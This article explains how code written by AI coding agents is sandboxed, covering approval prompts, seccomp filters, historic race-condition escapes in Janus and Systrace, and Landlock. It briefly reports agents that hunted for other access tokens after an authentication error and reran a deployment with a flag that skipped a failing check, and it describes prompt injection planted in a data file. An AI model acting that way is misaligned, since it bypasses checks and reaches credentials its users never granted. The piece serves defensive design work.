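# Sandboxing model-generated code: how isolation is designed, and whether a confined process may observe its restrictions

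## What does it mean to sandbox code that a model wrote?

A sandbox limits what a running program can do, and it enforces those limits from outside the program so that the program's own code cannot lift them. Browsers run web pages in sandboxes, and phones run apps in them, because the device's owner did not write the software and cannot practically check it. Language models have added a new case, because a model such as Claude or GPT can write a program that a computer runs a second later, before any person has read it.

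In principle, a person could read the code before it runs. Coding agents, products in which a language model writes commands, sees the results and writes the next ones, have usually asked the user to approve each risky command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it, and the rate fell to about 5% among testers who had seen fifty or more prompts by then. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, and testers have less to lose than people working on their own code. But even if real users refused three times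 as often, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

### One script, followed through the machine

Suppose a developer asks an agent to summarise last year's sales. The model writes a Python script that reads a table from sales.csv, installs a package it needs for the charts, and runs the project's tests to check that nothing broke.

The script is only text until the agent runs it as a process, which is a running program with its own memory and the identity of the user who started it. A process can do arithmetic in its own memory without help, but the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, controls access to the disk, the network and other processes. To reach any of these, the process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel to do one specific thing.

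On Linux, a process opens sales.csv by making a system call named openat, which includes the file's path and the kind of access the process needs. The kernel checks whether the user may read the file. If so, it returns a file descriptor, a small whole number such as 3, which the process then uses instead of the path to read the file. If the call fails, the kernel returns an error code. ENOENT means that the file doesn't exist, EACCES that the file's permissions rule out the access, EPERM that the operation is not permitted, and ENOSYS that the kernel doesn't have that system call. Python turns the code into an error message, which the model in a coding agent reads before it writes the next command. The model will probably respond differently to "no such file" than to "permission denied".

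In the install step, the script starts pip, Python's package installer, as a second process, using the system call execve, which loads a new program. Pip downloads packages from a public registry and writes them to disk. Some packages run their own code during installation, so a stranger's program may be running too. The tests then start further processes. All of these processes run as the developer's user, and the kernel's ordinary permission checks go by user, so each process can do nearly everything the developer can.

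| Step of the script | What it needs | What the developer's account also puts in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sales table | One file, to read | SSH keys (which log the developer in to other machines), stored passwords and tokens, the source code of every other project |
| Install a package | One registry, one folder to write to | Any server on the internet, the employer's internal servers, files that run at the next login |
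| Run the tests | The project folder, the right to start processes | The developer's other running programs, and any database the machine can log in to |

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for agents whose code runs on a developer's machine, alongside the editor, SSH keys and source trees. Wang and Zheng conclude that a sandbox there has to block access to the rest of the home directory by default. It also has to work without administrator rights, which developers often cannot use freely, and start fast, because one task can launch dozens of short commands a minute.

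### What can go wrong

The most obvious danger is a mistake, such as a script deleting "temporary" files that another project also uses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the automatic check that replaces approval prompts, lists honest mistakes among four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. For example, the agent may think that a shared resource belongs to a test, or that a code branch is its own when it isn't.

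An attacker may also be involved. The model has to look at sales.csv to write the script, and a cell in that file might contain an instruction telling the model to send another file to some address. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls this indirect prompt injection, in which malicious instructions sit in outside data that the model processes. The attacker is whoever supplied the data, whereas in direct prompt injection it is the user. Wang and Zheng add that the danger becomes real when one context combines private data, a way to communicate with the outside, and untrusted content. Even a script as ordinary as the sales script involves all three.

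Anthropic calls an agent overeager when it understands the task and is working on it, but takes steps the user would not have approved. This behaviour involves neither a factual error nor an attacker. In one case from the company's incident log, an agent met an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens without asking. In another, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with a flag that skipped the check. The last of Anthropic's four reasons is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, but it wrote this before the incidents of summer 2026.

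The cause of a bad command hardly matters when deciding what to block. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't be extracted from it, whether by a user, an inventive model or an attacker. The cause does matter after the block, because a buggy script stops at the first refusal, while an overeager agent looks for another way, as the one with the skipped check did. A design that stops a single bad command may not stop the fifteenth variation on it.

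A sandbox limits the damage a bad command can do, but does little to make bad commands rarer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says that better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with every new kind of access. Sandboxing also requires trusting some components. Wang and Zheng trust the kernel, their supervising process and the program that runs the agent, and they leave kernel flaws out of scope. A reader who does not want to trust the host's kernel that far needs a different design.

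### Where such code runs

Code is hardest to sandbox on a developer's workstation, because so much of value is within reach. In hosted execution, the provider of a chatbot or agent runs the code on its own servers, away from the user's SSH keys, and worries about its own network and other customers. According to Willison, Anthropic's chat product, Claude.ai, runs code under gVisor, a program that handles system calls in place of the host's kernel.

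Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with unit tests. They drew 200 programs per problem from a model and ran them against the tests, so one full measurement involved 32,800 programs, too many to read. They used a sandbox because public programs have unknown intent and generated ones are often incorrect. Their goals, which still serve as a fair specification, were to prevent programs from modifying the host or network, installing themselves there permanently, reaching sensitive resources, or carrying data out. They put gVisor between the programs and the host, and added firewall rules that blocked every connection except those that controlled the experiment.

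This kind of grading has since moved into training, where the test results become the model's reward. *Code-A1* (2026) trains one model to write code and another to write tests, and sends each training step's programs to a sandbox service as a single batch. A reference solution first filters out faulty tests, the remaining tests score the generated code, and the sandboxed run returns the results as printed text. The code under test can presumably print text too, so the score needs protection as well as the host. *SandboxEval* (2025) examines the more basic question of whether a test infrastructure is fit to run untrusted code, and tries its method on a live cloud system that assesses model-written programs.

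### Least privilege, for a job that nobody has described

The standard answer to the problem in the table above is least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight design principles and says that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The aim is to limit the damage from an accident or error. The sales script would get access to only one file, one registry and one folder, so it could not reach the SSH keys whatever it did.

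Writing a sandbox policy for a known program is laborious but possible. The maker of a PDF viewer can record which files and system calls the viewer uses, turn that record into an allowlist (a policy that blocks everything not listed), and ship it with the program. With model-written code, somebody has to write the policy before the code exists. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, gave models a nearly bare Linux sandbox and let them choose what to install. One model had to predict properties of molecules from the names of compounds. It installed a Python chemistry package, which failed to load because of a version conflict, and then installed a Java runtime and a Java library that converts chemical names into structures. I doubt that a policy written in advance for chemistry questions would have included Java.

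The access a script needs can also change during a run. Wang and Zheng note that an install step needs the network and write access to the package folder, while the test step that follows should have neither. A single fixed policy for the whole script has to allow whatever any step requires, so the tests keep the installer's network access. An agent can partly solve this by running each command in its own sandbox, but a script that installs and tests in one command can't be split this way. Wang and Zheng propose that the program running the agent detect when the test runner starts and tighten the policy then.

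Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a system should list what is permitted and refuse everything else, a principle they call fail-safe defaults. Listing only what is forbidden can look easier, since a script's needs are open-ended and the things it should never touch are fairly few. But a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, and normal use may never reveal it, whereas a mistake in a list of permissions blocks something legitimate and somebody notices quickly. The argument still holds for generated code, but following it now takes more work because legitimate actions are blocked all the time. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

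### Keeping information in

Least privilege limits what a program may access, but not what it may do with data it is allowed to read, and the script has to read the sales figures. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the service's owner. If the service computes a wrong answer, the customer has that answer as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

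Lampson sorts possible leaks by the channel they use. Some go through storage, such as a file that the service writes and its owner later reads. Others go through legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, which the owner has to see and which can encode a few bits about the data. The rest go through covert channels, which were not meant for communication. For example, a program can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can measure the slowdown. Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, forbids the confined program to call any other program, including the operating system. This rule works, but he calls it impractical. Under it, the sales script could not open its file. Where a covert channel is impractical to block, he suggests limiting how much information it can carry.

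Today, a permitted network connection can leak data much as the bill could in Lampson's example. Wang and Zheng note that a program allowed to contact one internet address may be able to reach an attacker's service behind the same address, so a list of allowed addresses is necessary but not sufficient. They exclude side channels, which are closely related to Lampson's covert channels.

Lampson describes confinement as a constraint on a particular run rather than an intrinsic property of the program, so the same generated script can run freely on one machine and under tight limits on another. He does not promise that a program that works unconfined will still work when confined. One of his examples also shows that a refusal carries information. If the system won't open a file while another program has it open, whether an attempt to open it succeeds or fails transmits one bit.

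### The model, the harness and the confined process

In most coding agents, the model runs on a server outside the sandbox, although people often speak of sandboxing a model. It takes in text and produces text, and makes no system calls on the developer's machine. A second program, the harness, passes text to and from the model and runs the commands that the model writes. The sandbox confines the processes that the harness starts, which here are pip, the tests and the Python interpreter running the sales script.

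Cheng and colleagues describe a loop in which the model writes a tool call, such as a shell command, and the harness executes it in the sandbox, then appends the call and its output to the history that the model reads on the next turn. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the turns run out. Controls can sit at different points in the loop. Anthropic's automatic check sits in the harness and evaluates a command before it runs. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study, and in an earlier Anthropic test it let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. A sandbox acts later and only on the system calls that the process makes, regardless of what the command was for.

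The distinction between the process and the model matters just as much for what each can know about the restrictions. The process can detect its limits through error codes and, where the system allows it, by querying them. The model receives whatever information the harness passes on, which can be more than the process could find out or much less. Cheng and colleagues tell the model in its instructions that it is in a safe, isolated space where it may explore freely. Claude Code's automatic check returns a denial with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block.

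A designer has to decide what the confined process may do and what it may know about its restrictions. For the second decision, Saltzer and Schroeder offer the principle of open design, which says that protection should depend on attackers lacking specific keys or passwords, not on their ignorance of the mechanism. They add that people used to military security would often keep the design secret anyway, since secrecy makes a break-in harder and more likely to be caught. Neither view quite covers the policy for a single run, with its particular folders and servers. That policy is more specific than a mechanism, but it isn't a key, because knowing it does not by itself give access to anything.

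## How does a system call filter decide what to let through?

On Linux, a sandbox can check each system call using a kernel facility named seccomp (short for "secure computing"). A process gives the kernel a small program called a filter. The kernel then runs the filter every time the process makes a system call, and the filter's result determines whether the call goes ahead.

Seccomp also has an older, simpler strict mode, which uses no filter and permits a fixed list of four calls: read, write, _exit and sigreturn (which ends the handling of a signal). The kernel kills a process that makes any other call. According to the Linux manual page *seccomp(2)*, strict mode suits number-crunching programs that execute untrusted byte code from a pipe or socket.

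In strict mode, the sales script could read sales.csv if the harness had already opened the file for it, but the kernel would kill it for trying to open a file itself. The kernel would even kill it for finishing normally, because the C library's exit function makes a different call, exit_group, which isn't on the list. Filter mode, which reached x86 processors with Linux 3.5 in 2012, lets whoever writes the filter choose the list.

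### What goes into a filter and what comes out

Programmers write filters in the language of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which was originally used to select network packets. A filter can load a number, compare it with another, jump ahead depending on the result, and return a value. Every check ends quickly because a filter can only jump forward, so it can't loop, and it can have at most 4,096 instructions.

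For each call, the kernel gives the filter a read-only 64-byte record. The record contains the system call number, a code for the processor architecture whose calling convention the process used, the address of the machine instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments of eight bytes each. The filter receives no other information and stores nothing about earlier calls.

The filter returns a 32-bit number. The upper half specifies an action, and the lower half can carry extra data such as an error code. The table lists the actions in order of precedence, which matters when a process has several filters.

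| Action | What the kernel does with the call | What the process gets |
|---|---|---|
| KILL_PROCESS | Drops it and ends the whole process | Nothing, but its parent can tell that the signal SIGSYS ended it |
| KILL_THREAD | Drops it and ends the thread that made it | The other threads continue, often in an inconsistent state |
| TRAP | Drops it | A signal, whose handler can look up the call and supply a result |
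| ERRNO | Drops it | The error code in the filter's answer |
| USER_NOTIF | Holds it until a supervisor replies | The supervisor's result, or that of the real call |
| TRACE | Notifies a tracer, a process with debugger-like powers, which can skip or change the call | The result, or ENOSYS if there is no tracer |
| LOG | Records it, then runs it | The normal result |
| ALLOW | Runs it | The normal result |

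A filter usually responds to a forbidden call by killing the process or returning an error. Killing the process stops a hostile program at its first forbidden call, but it can also end an hour of tests because one library tried an optional feature. Returning an error lets the program fall back on something else, and the error code affects what the program can infer about its sandbox.

A developer can use LOG to find out which calls a program needs before writing an allowlist. For model-written code, the logs can cover only scripts the model has already written.

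### A filter for the sales script

Suppose that the Python interpreter has started and has already opened sales.csv as descriptor 3. The script now only has to read the table, print a summary and exit. A filter for this stage fits in nine instructions, here in words:

```
0  load the architecture code
1  if it is x86-64, continue; otherwise go to 8
2  load the system call number
3  if it is 0 (read), go to 7
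4  if it is 1 (write), go to 7
5  if it is 231 (exit_group), go to 7
6  return ERRNO with the code EPERM
7  return ALLOW
8  return KILL_PROCESS
```

When the script reads 4,096 bytes of the table, the record contains call number 0, the code for x86-64, and the arguments 3 (the descriptor), a memory address for the data, and 4,096. The architecture matches at instruction 1 and the call number matches at instruction 3, so the filter jumps to instruction 7 and returns ALLOW. The kernel then carries out the read.

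Now suppose the script tries to send the table to a server. The process must first create a network socket with the system call `socket`, which is number 41. Instructions 3, 4 and 5 find no match, so instruction 6 returns `EPERM`. The kernel creates no socket, Python raises a `PermissionError`, and the harness will probably pass "Operation not permitted" on to the model.

The filter refuses every system call that isn't on its list, so it blocks sockets without any instruction that mentions them. It also refuses openat and execve, so the interpreter has to start before the filter takes effect. In practice, Python also needs calls that allocate memory, among many others, so a usable list is much longer.

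A more permissive filter could also examine the arguments. The first argument of socket gives the kind of network, so a filter can permit sockets for talking to other processes on the same machine and refuse internet ones. But comparing arguments is easy to get wrong. A filter loads four bytes at a time while each argument has eight, and for some arguments the kernel ignores the upper four, so two different values can make the same request. Linux man-pages strongly recommend allowlists partly for this reason, since a list of forbidden values may contain only one of the two.

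### Why the architecture comes first

The meaning of a system call number depends on the calling convention. A 64-bit Linux kernel on an Intel or AMD processor usually also accepts calls in the older 32-bit convention, which numbers them differently. In the 64-bit convention, number 11 is munmap, a harmless call that releases memory, but in the 32-bit convention it is execve. A filter that permits number 11 without checking the architecture therefore permits both. The Linux kernel document *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes leaving out this check as the biggest pitfall in using filters.

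Another calling convention, x32, has the same architecture code as ordinary 64-bit calls and differs only in one bit of the call number. The filter above refuses x32 calls without any extra instruction because their numbers aren't on its list of allowed calls. A filter that lists forbidden calls would have to include each one twice, which supports Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for listing permissions instead of prohibitions.

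A function's name doesn't reliably show which system call it makes. In the GNU C library, the function `open` made the `open` system call until version 2.26, when it switched to `openat`. An allowlist that includes `open` but not `openat` would therefore break programs after a library update. Some functions that read the clock normally make no system call, because the kernel places the code and data they need in the process's own memory, so a filter has no effect on them.

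### Installing filters and adding more

A harness can install the filter before Python starts if it uses a longer allowlist that includes execve. The harness creates a child process, which installs the filter on itself and then loads Python. A process cannot remove its own filter. The filter survives execve, and new processes inherit it, so it also covers pip, any code that a package runs during installation, and the tests.

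A confined process can add filters if its existing ones permit the calls for doing so, but new filters can only tighten its restrictions. The kernel runs every filter at each system call, starting with the newest, and applies the result with the highest precedence. If one filter returns ALLOW for socket and another returns ERRNO, the process gets an error, regardless of which filter was added first.

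Stacking filters helps with the problem Wang and Zheng raised, where the installer needs the network but the tests should not have it. The process that starts the tests can add a second filter that blocks sockets, while pip runs under the first filter alone. But a process has to install a filter on itself, so the harness can't add one to a shell that is already running. Either a process inside the sandbox has to add the filter before the tests start, or the harness has to start the tests as a separate command.

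A process must set its no_new_privs flag before it can install a filter, unless it has the relevant administrator right. Otherwise, the kernel refuses with EACCES. This rule guards against the misuse of set-user-ID programs, which run with the rights of the file's owner (often the administrator), whoever starts them. Such a program may do one privileged thing and then give up its rights by calling setuid. Without this rule, a malicious user could install a filter that reports success for setuid without running it, and then start the program. The program would run the rest of its code with full rights, although that code was written to run without them.

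A filter can cause the same trouble even when it correctly reports that it refused a call, because some programs ignore the error. Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) found several common FreeBSD background services that never checked whether setuid had failed, so they would continue even if it had. With no_new_privs set, execve no longer grants extra rights, so a program started under a filter has none to keep by accident. But a coding agent then can't use sudo, the usual command for running something as administrator, inside the sandbox.

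### An address instead of a file name

The nine-instruction filter refuses every openat call, which avoids the hardest problem, determining which file the process is opening. But most scripts have to open files, and a filter that permits openat can't determine which ones.

A filter cannot permit one readable file and refuse another, because it cannot read the path being opened. When the script opens sales.csv, the second argument of openat is the memory address where the text "sales.csv" begins, and the BPF language available to filters has no instruction for reading the memory at that address. If the script opens the developer's SSH key instead, the record the filter receives may look exactly the same. The filter can check the flags in the third argument, so it can permit opening files for reading and refuse opening them for writing.

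File names are only one example. MIT's *6.1810 2025 Lecture 7* (2025), notes from an operating systems course, lists several arguments that don't contain enough information for a decision. What a relative path refers to depends on the process's current folder, and what descriptor 5 refers to depends on the process's table of open files. The filter doesn't have this information, although the kernel does.

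The restriction is deliberate. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it protects seccomp filters from an error common in earlier tools, which did look up the file name.

### When the name changes after the check

*A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) describes Janus, one of the first system call filters. Browsers at the time passed downloaded documents to separate viewers such as ghostscript, which had more than 60,000 lines of code, and anyone could send these viewers a hostile file. Janus ran as an ordinary process next to the viewer and used the Solaris operating system's debugging interface to stop the viewer at selected system calls. It refused every call that no rule permitted. When the viewer called `open`, Janus read the path and compared it with rules such as `allow read,write /tmp/*`. It let all reads and writes through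 because a process needs a descriptor to read or write, and Janus had already checked how the viewer got one.

Goldberg and colleagues chose a separate process because a mistake in new kernel code could make the whole machine less secure. Users could also install the separate process without an administrator. But this design left a gap between when the process checked the path and when the kernel read the path again to open the file.

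Garfinkel, who worked on a later version of Janus, described how a system call's arguments can change after Janus checks them. Suppose a process asks to open a permitted file, and Janus reads the path and approves it. Before the kernel reads the path, another thread that shares the process's memory replaces it with a different one. The kernel then opens a file that Janus never approved. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race.

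As Garfinkel explains, the race affects only arguments stored in the process's memory, such as paths and network addresses. The process passes plain numbers in processor registers, which the kernel copies as soon as the call begins, so other threads can't change them. A seccomp filter works only on these copies, so the call number it checks is the one the kernel uses.

Copying the path would fix only part of the problem, because the same path can later lead to a different file. A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another path, and another process can replace it between the check and the use. Garfinkel tried three sets of rules to deal with links. The first refused to create links to protected files, the second refused to create or rename links at all, and the third refused to open files through them. Each left a gap, and he concluded that forbidding some calls could not by itself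 solve the problem in general.

The Janus team also missed a simpler error. Janus kept a list of what each file descriptor referred to, but it didn't account for a call that duplicates descriptors. Experienced Unix programmers wrote that code and several other people read it over the following years, but the error was found only during a rewrite.

The later version of Janus reduced the danger with a kernel module that copied each path into kernel memory before the check, and the kernel then used that copy. The copying code made up about a quarter of the module, which had under 2,000 lines. Janus still did not support multithreaded programs, because threads share other things, such as the current directory and the table of open files.

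Systrace, described in Provos's *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (2003), took a similar approach. The kernel handled simple decisions itself and sent the others to a separate policy process. That process worked out the full path with every link resolved, and the kernel used that path and refused to follow any further links. Provos was too confident in writing that evasion attacks were no longer possible. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), a security researcher described presenting a paper on compromising such tools, including Systrace.

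### Letting a supervisor decide

Since Linux 5.0, seccomp has been able to pass a decision to another process itself. If the filter returns USER_NOTIF, the kernel puts the confined process to sleep and notifies a supervisor outside the sandbox. The supervisor gets the same record as the filter but, unlike the filter, can also read the confined process's memory if it has the necessary rights.

If the filter returns USER_NOTIF for openat and the script opens sales.csv, the supervisor reads the path from the script's memory at the address given in the notification. It then has to check with the kernel that the notification is still valid, because a signal may have interrupted the call and the memory may now hold something else, or the process may have ended and another may have taken its process ID.

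The supervisor can then tell the kernel to continue with the original call, or supply a result itself, either an error or a success. Since Linux 5.9, it can also open the file on the script's behalf and place the descriptor in the script's table of open files.

The supervisor may give the confined process a result that the real call could not have produced. In the sample program in the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the supervisor creates a folder for the process and returns 6, the length of the folder's path, whereas the real mkdir call returns 0 when it succeeds.

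The same manual page, *seccomp_unotify.2*, warns that user notification "must not be used to make security policy decisions about the system call". Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk added this warning after a report from Jann Horn, another developer. The race that troubled Janus can occur here too. If the supervisor approves a path and replies "continue", the kernel reads the path from the process's memory again, and another thread may have changed it. The supervisor should therefore reply "continue" only if the kernel or another security mechanism would block the changed call.

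The warning covers the whole mechanism, but the race it describes comes from the "continue" reply. If a supervisor copies the path, checks its own copy and opens the file itself, the kernel doesn't need to read the script's version. Linux kernel documentation recommends copying all arguments before making any policy decision, and describes the resulting decision as atomic, meaning that nothing can interrupt it halfway. The two documents seem to disagree about how much a careful supervisor can achieve.

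The kernel documentation seems right about the argument race, but the supervisor still has to deal with symbolic links, as Janus did. A newer call, openat2, can refuse to follow them, which Garfinkel's rules could not reliably do. A supervisor that opens files also becomes part of the attack surface, because a confined process controls much of its input. It makes sense to use a supervisor for exceptions, such as a container that needs to mount a disk, and another mechanism to control file access.

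If the supervisor exits, the calls it would have decided on fail with ENOSYS rather than being let through. A confined process that is allowed to add its own filters can make a call return an error before the supervisor is notified. The call still doesn't run, but it will be missing from any record the supervisor keeps of such calls.

A recently added option restarts a call if a signal interrupts it before the supervisor has received the notification. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the supervisor must check the restarted call as a new call, because the option does not prevent time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) races.

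The TRACE action also hands calls to another process. Before Linux 4.8, the kernel did not run the filter again after a tracer changed a call, so a confined process that could trace another could escape. The Linux man-pages warn about this only for those older kernels, while the kernel's own documentation still gives the warning without specifying a version.

### What the checks cost

A filter runs at every system call, including the many reads and writes that nobody wants to block. In *seccomp*, a set of Linux kernel patches, Zhu (2020) measured this overhead with getpid, a call that does little more than return the process's ID. Each measurement covered 200 million calls.

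| Filters on the process | Time per call | Added by seccomp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 646 ns | |
| One, with cached result | 675 ns | 29 ns |
| Two, with cached results | 675 ns | 29 ns |
| Three, run in full | 732 ns | 86 ns |
| Four, run in full | 752 ns | 106 ns |

The patches introduced the cached results. Zhu had noticed that common filters, such as the one from the container system Docker, base most decisions on the call number alone, so those decisions don't need to be repeated millions of times. When a process installs a filter, the kernel now tests it on every call number for each architecture and tracks which parts of the record the filter reads. If the filter returns ALLOW after reading only the number and the architecture, the kernel sets one bit for that call. From then on, it lets the call through without running the filter.

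With the filter for the sales script, the kernel would set this bit for read, write and exit_group. It would still run the filter for socket, because it caches only decisions to allow a call. It would also run the filter whenever the decision depends on an argument, such as the kind of socket. The cache makes calls faster without changing any decision. Kees Cook, a kernel developer, accepted four of the five patches and deferred the fifth, which would have made the cache readable from outside the kernel. That raises the question of who should be allowed to read it.

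The cache probably saves more time in practice than the table shows. The test filters were very short, and each filter that ran in full added about 20 ns. Zhu reports that real filters often check the call number against a long list one entry at a time, so a call near the end of the list takes longer.

Referring a call to another process takes far longer. Provos measured a similarly trivial call on a 1.14 GHz Pentium III. It took 0.35 microseconds without Systrace, 0.46 when the kernel decided, and 37.71 when the policy process decided, mostly because the processor had to switch to that process and back. If a test suite makes a million system calls, a cached filter adds about 0.03 seconds at Zhu's rate, while a policy process would add about 37 seconds at Provos's. Modern processors are much faster, but using a supervisor still requires both switches, so it is practical for an occasional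 openat or mount but a poor choice for every read.

### A tool for building sandboxes

Every process can normally make a large number of system calls. Most programs leave many of them unused, and developers keep finding bugs in the kernel code that implements them. A filter blocks the unused calls so that a confined process can't exploit bugs in them. According to the Linux kernel documentation, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox", and seccomp is a tool for people who build sandboxes.

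This is not enough. The filter for the sales script permits write on every descriptor, whether it belongs to a file or a network connection. If the harness leaves a connection open when the script starts, the script can send the whole sales table through it, even though the filter refuses every new socket. Garfinkel lists other indirect routes. One process can pass an open descriptor to another over a local socket, and a crashing process can create a file without opening anything, because the kernel saves a copy of its memory to disk.

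For rules about files and information flow, the kernel documentation recommends combining filters with other protections, possibly including a Linux Security Module, which is a part of the kernel that adds its own access checks. The module makes these checks during the call, after the kernel has copied the path and found the file, so another thread can no longer swap the path between the check and the use.

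## How can a sandbox restrict files and network access instead of calls?

A seccomp filter can refuse every openat call, but it can't allow access to sales.csv while blocking the developer's SSH key. Landlock, a Linux Security Module in the kernel since Linux 5.13, can make that distinction. A Landlock policy specifies folders and network ports. The module's maintainer, Salaün (2026), describes it in *Landlock* as a way for any process, including one without administrator rights, to restrict itself and its future children.

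### Declare, allow, restrict

A process sets up Landlock in three steps, each with its own system call. For the sales script, the harness creates a child process that takes these steps and then loads Python. A simplified policy looks like this:

```
1  handle    reading, listing, writing, creating, deleting and executing files;
             TCP connections; UDP messages
2  allow     reading, listing and executing beneath /usr
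   allow     reading, listing, writing, creating and deleting beneath /home/dev/sales
   allow     TCP connections to port 443
3  restrict  this process, permanently
```

Step 1 creates a ruleset and declares which kinds of access it handles. The kernel refuses a handled kind unless a rule allows it, and leaves almost every other kind unrestricted. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, the kernel would refuse those other kinds too. Salaün's reason for the exception is that a kernel update that adds new kinds of access would otherwise make existing sandboxes stricter and break the programs in them.

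Step 2 adds the rules. To specify a folder, the process opens it and passes the descriptor, so the rule applies to that folder and everything beneath it, even if the folder is later renamed. A network rule contains only a port number. Pip would also have to look up the registry's address, which requires three more rules in the example in Salaün's documentation: one for TCP connections to port 53, one for UDP messages to port 53, and one for using any free local port to send those messages.

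Step 3 applies the ruleset. As with seccomp, the process needs either the no_new_privs flag or an administrator right. From then on, Python, pip and the tests all get EACCES if they try to open the SSH key, and none of them can lift the restriction. But files that the process opened earlier stay usable. Like the seccomp filter, Landlock also won't stop the script from writing to a network connection that the harness left open.

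A script might also try to move a file from a folder with few rights to one with more. The kernel refuses with the error code EXDEV, which normally means that the two folders are on different disks. Many programs then copy the file and delete the original instead, which works if the rules allow both operations.

### Why a second ruleset can't give anything back

A process can apply more rulesets later, and each becomes another layer. Within a layer, it is enough if one rule on the way to the file allows the access. Across layers, every layer has to allow it, and so do the system's ordinary permissions:

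allowed access = ordinary permissions ∩ layer 1 ∩ layer 2

Suppose layer 1 is the policy above. Before the tests start, their launcher adds layer 2, which handles the same kinds of access but allows only reading, listing and executing, and only beneath /usr and /home/dev. The rule for /home/dev is too broad, because that directory contains the SSH key.

| What the tests try | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Result |
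|---|---|---|---|
| Read sales.csv | Allows | Allows | Works |
| Change an installed package in the project folder | Allows | Refuses | Refused |
| Connect to port 443 | Allows | Refuses | Refused |
| Read the SSH key | Refuses | Allows | Refused |

The careless rule does no harm because a layer can only remove access. A harness can therefore let the code it runs add its own layers without checking them. Pip keeps its access to port 443 because it started before layer 2.

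Rules within a layer can only add access, which makes exceptions awkward. If a layer allows reading beneath /home/dev, no other rule in that layer can exclude the folder with the SSH key. The policy instead has to list the folders the script may read. The kernel also allows at most 16 layers, so a long chain of programs that each sandbox their children can reach the limit.

Landlock also prevents a confined process from using debugger-like powers to control processes outside its own domain and any domains nested inside it. Without this rule, the script could take control of the developer's editor and use it to read the key.

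### What version 12 covers

Over several years, Landlock's developers have added to the kinds of access it can restrict, and they number the versions of its interface. The October 2026 documentation describes version 12.

| Kind of access | Since version |
|---|---|
| Reading, writing, creating, deleting, listing and executing files | 1 |
| Moving or linking files between folders | 2 |
| Truncating files | 3 |
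| TCP, by port | 4 |
| Device-specific commands | 5 |
| Signals, and one kind of local socket, to processes outside the domain | 6 |
| Local sockets that have a file path | 9 |
| UDP, by port | 10 |
| Linux capabilities and namespaces | 12 |

Landlock versions 7, 8 and 11 changed logging and the way a process applies a ruleset. Linux 7.3 received the change that marks version 11 through Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (2026), so version 12 probably belongs to Linux 7.4. Linux 7.4 was still in testing when Larabel's *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements, AMD Ryzen Zen 6 Preparations* (2026) gave its expected release date as around 20 December.

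The controls in the last row of the table block one way of reaching more kernel code. Linux divides the administrator's power into capabilities, such as the right to mount disks. A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of part of the system, such as the file tree or the network. On many systems an ordinary process may create a user namespace, in which it holds every capability, and no_new_privs doesn't prevent this. Those capabilities apply only inside the namespace, but they let the process call kernel code it couldn't otherwise reach. According to *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, the controls on namespaces and capabilities are separate because acquiring a capability and using it are independent threats.

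Landlock can't yet restrict stat, which reports a file's size and dates, or chmod, which changes its permissions. The confined script couldn't read the SSH key, but it could make the key readable to every other user of the machine. A seccomp filter can refuse chmod altogether, but installers use chmod to make programs executable. Landlock's TCP rules can't specify a host. They also don't cover related protocols such as SCTP and MPTCP, so the sandbox needs a filter to refuse those sockets.

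The gaps are larger on an older kernel. Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, in which the program checks the version and drops any restrictions the kernel can't enforce. According to the version table in ManKier's *landlock*, Linux 6.7 added TCP control, so on Linux 6.6 the policy for the sales script would still protect the files but leave the network open, without any error. For a PDF viewer that protects its user against its own bugs, partial protection is better than none. A harness about to run untrusted code can refuse to run it, and probably should if the policy depends on a missing feature.

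### The same goal by other means

Bubblewrap, a small Linux launcher, uses namespaces to give a program a different file tree. It starts with an empty tree and adds folders from the real one through bind mounts, which make an existing folder appear at a second location, either read-only or writable. For the sales script, the harness would add /usr as read-only and the project folder as writable. The SSH key would then have no path inside the sandbox, and an attempt to open it would return ENOENT, the error for a file that doesn't exist. Bubblewrap can also give the program its own network namespace with no outside connection.

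Any user can run bubblewrap where the system permits unprivileged user namespaces, but some distributions restrict them. Salaün objects that namespaces were not designed for access control, lack fine-grained restrictions, and can cause security problems because they are complex. A process inside bubblewrap can apply Landlock, but a process already under Landlock's file restrictions can't start bubblewrap because it can't change mounts.

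On macOS, Apple's Seatbelt checks operations against a profile, which is a short text in a Lisp-like language:

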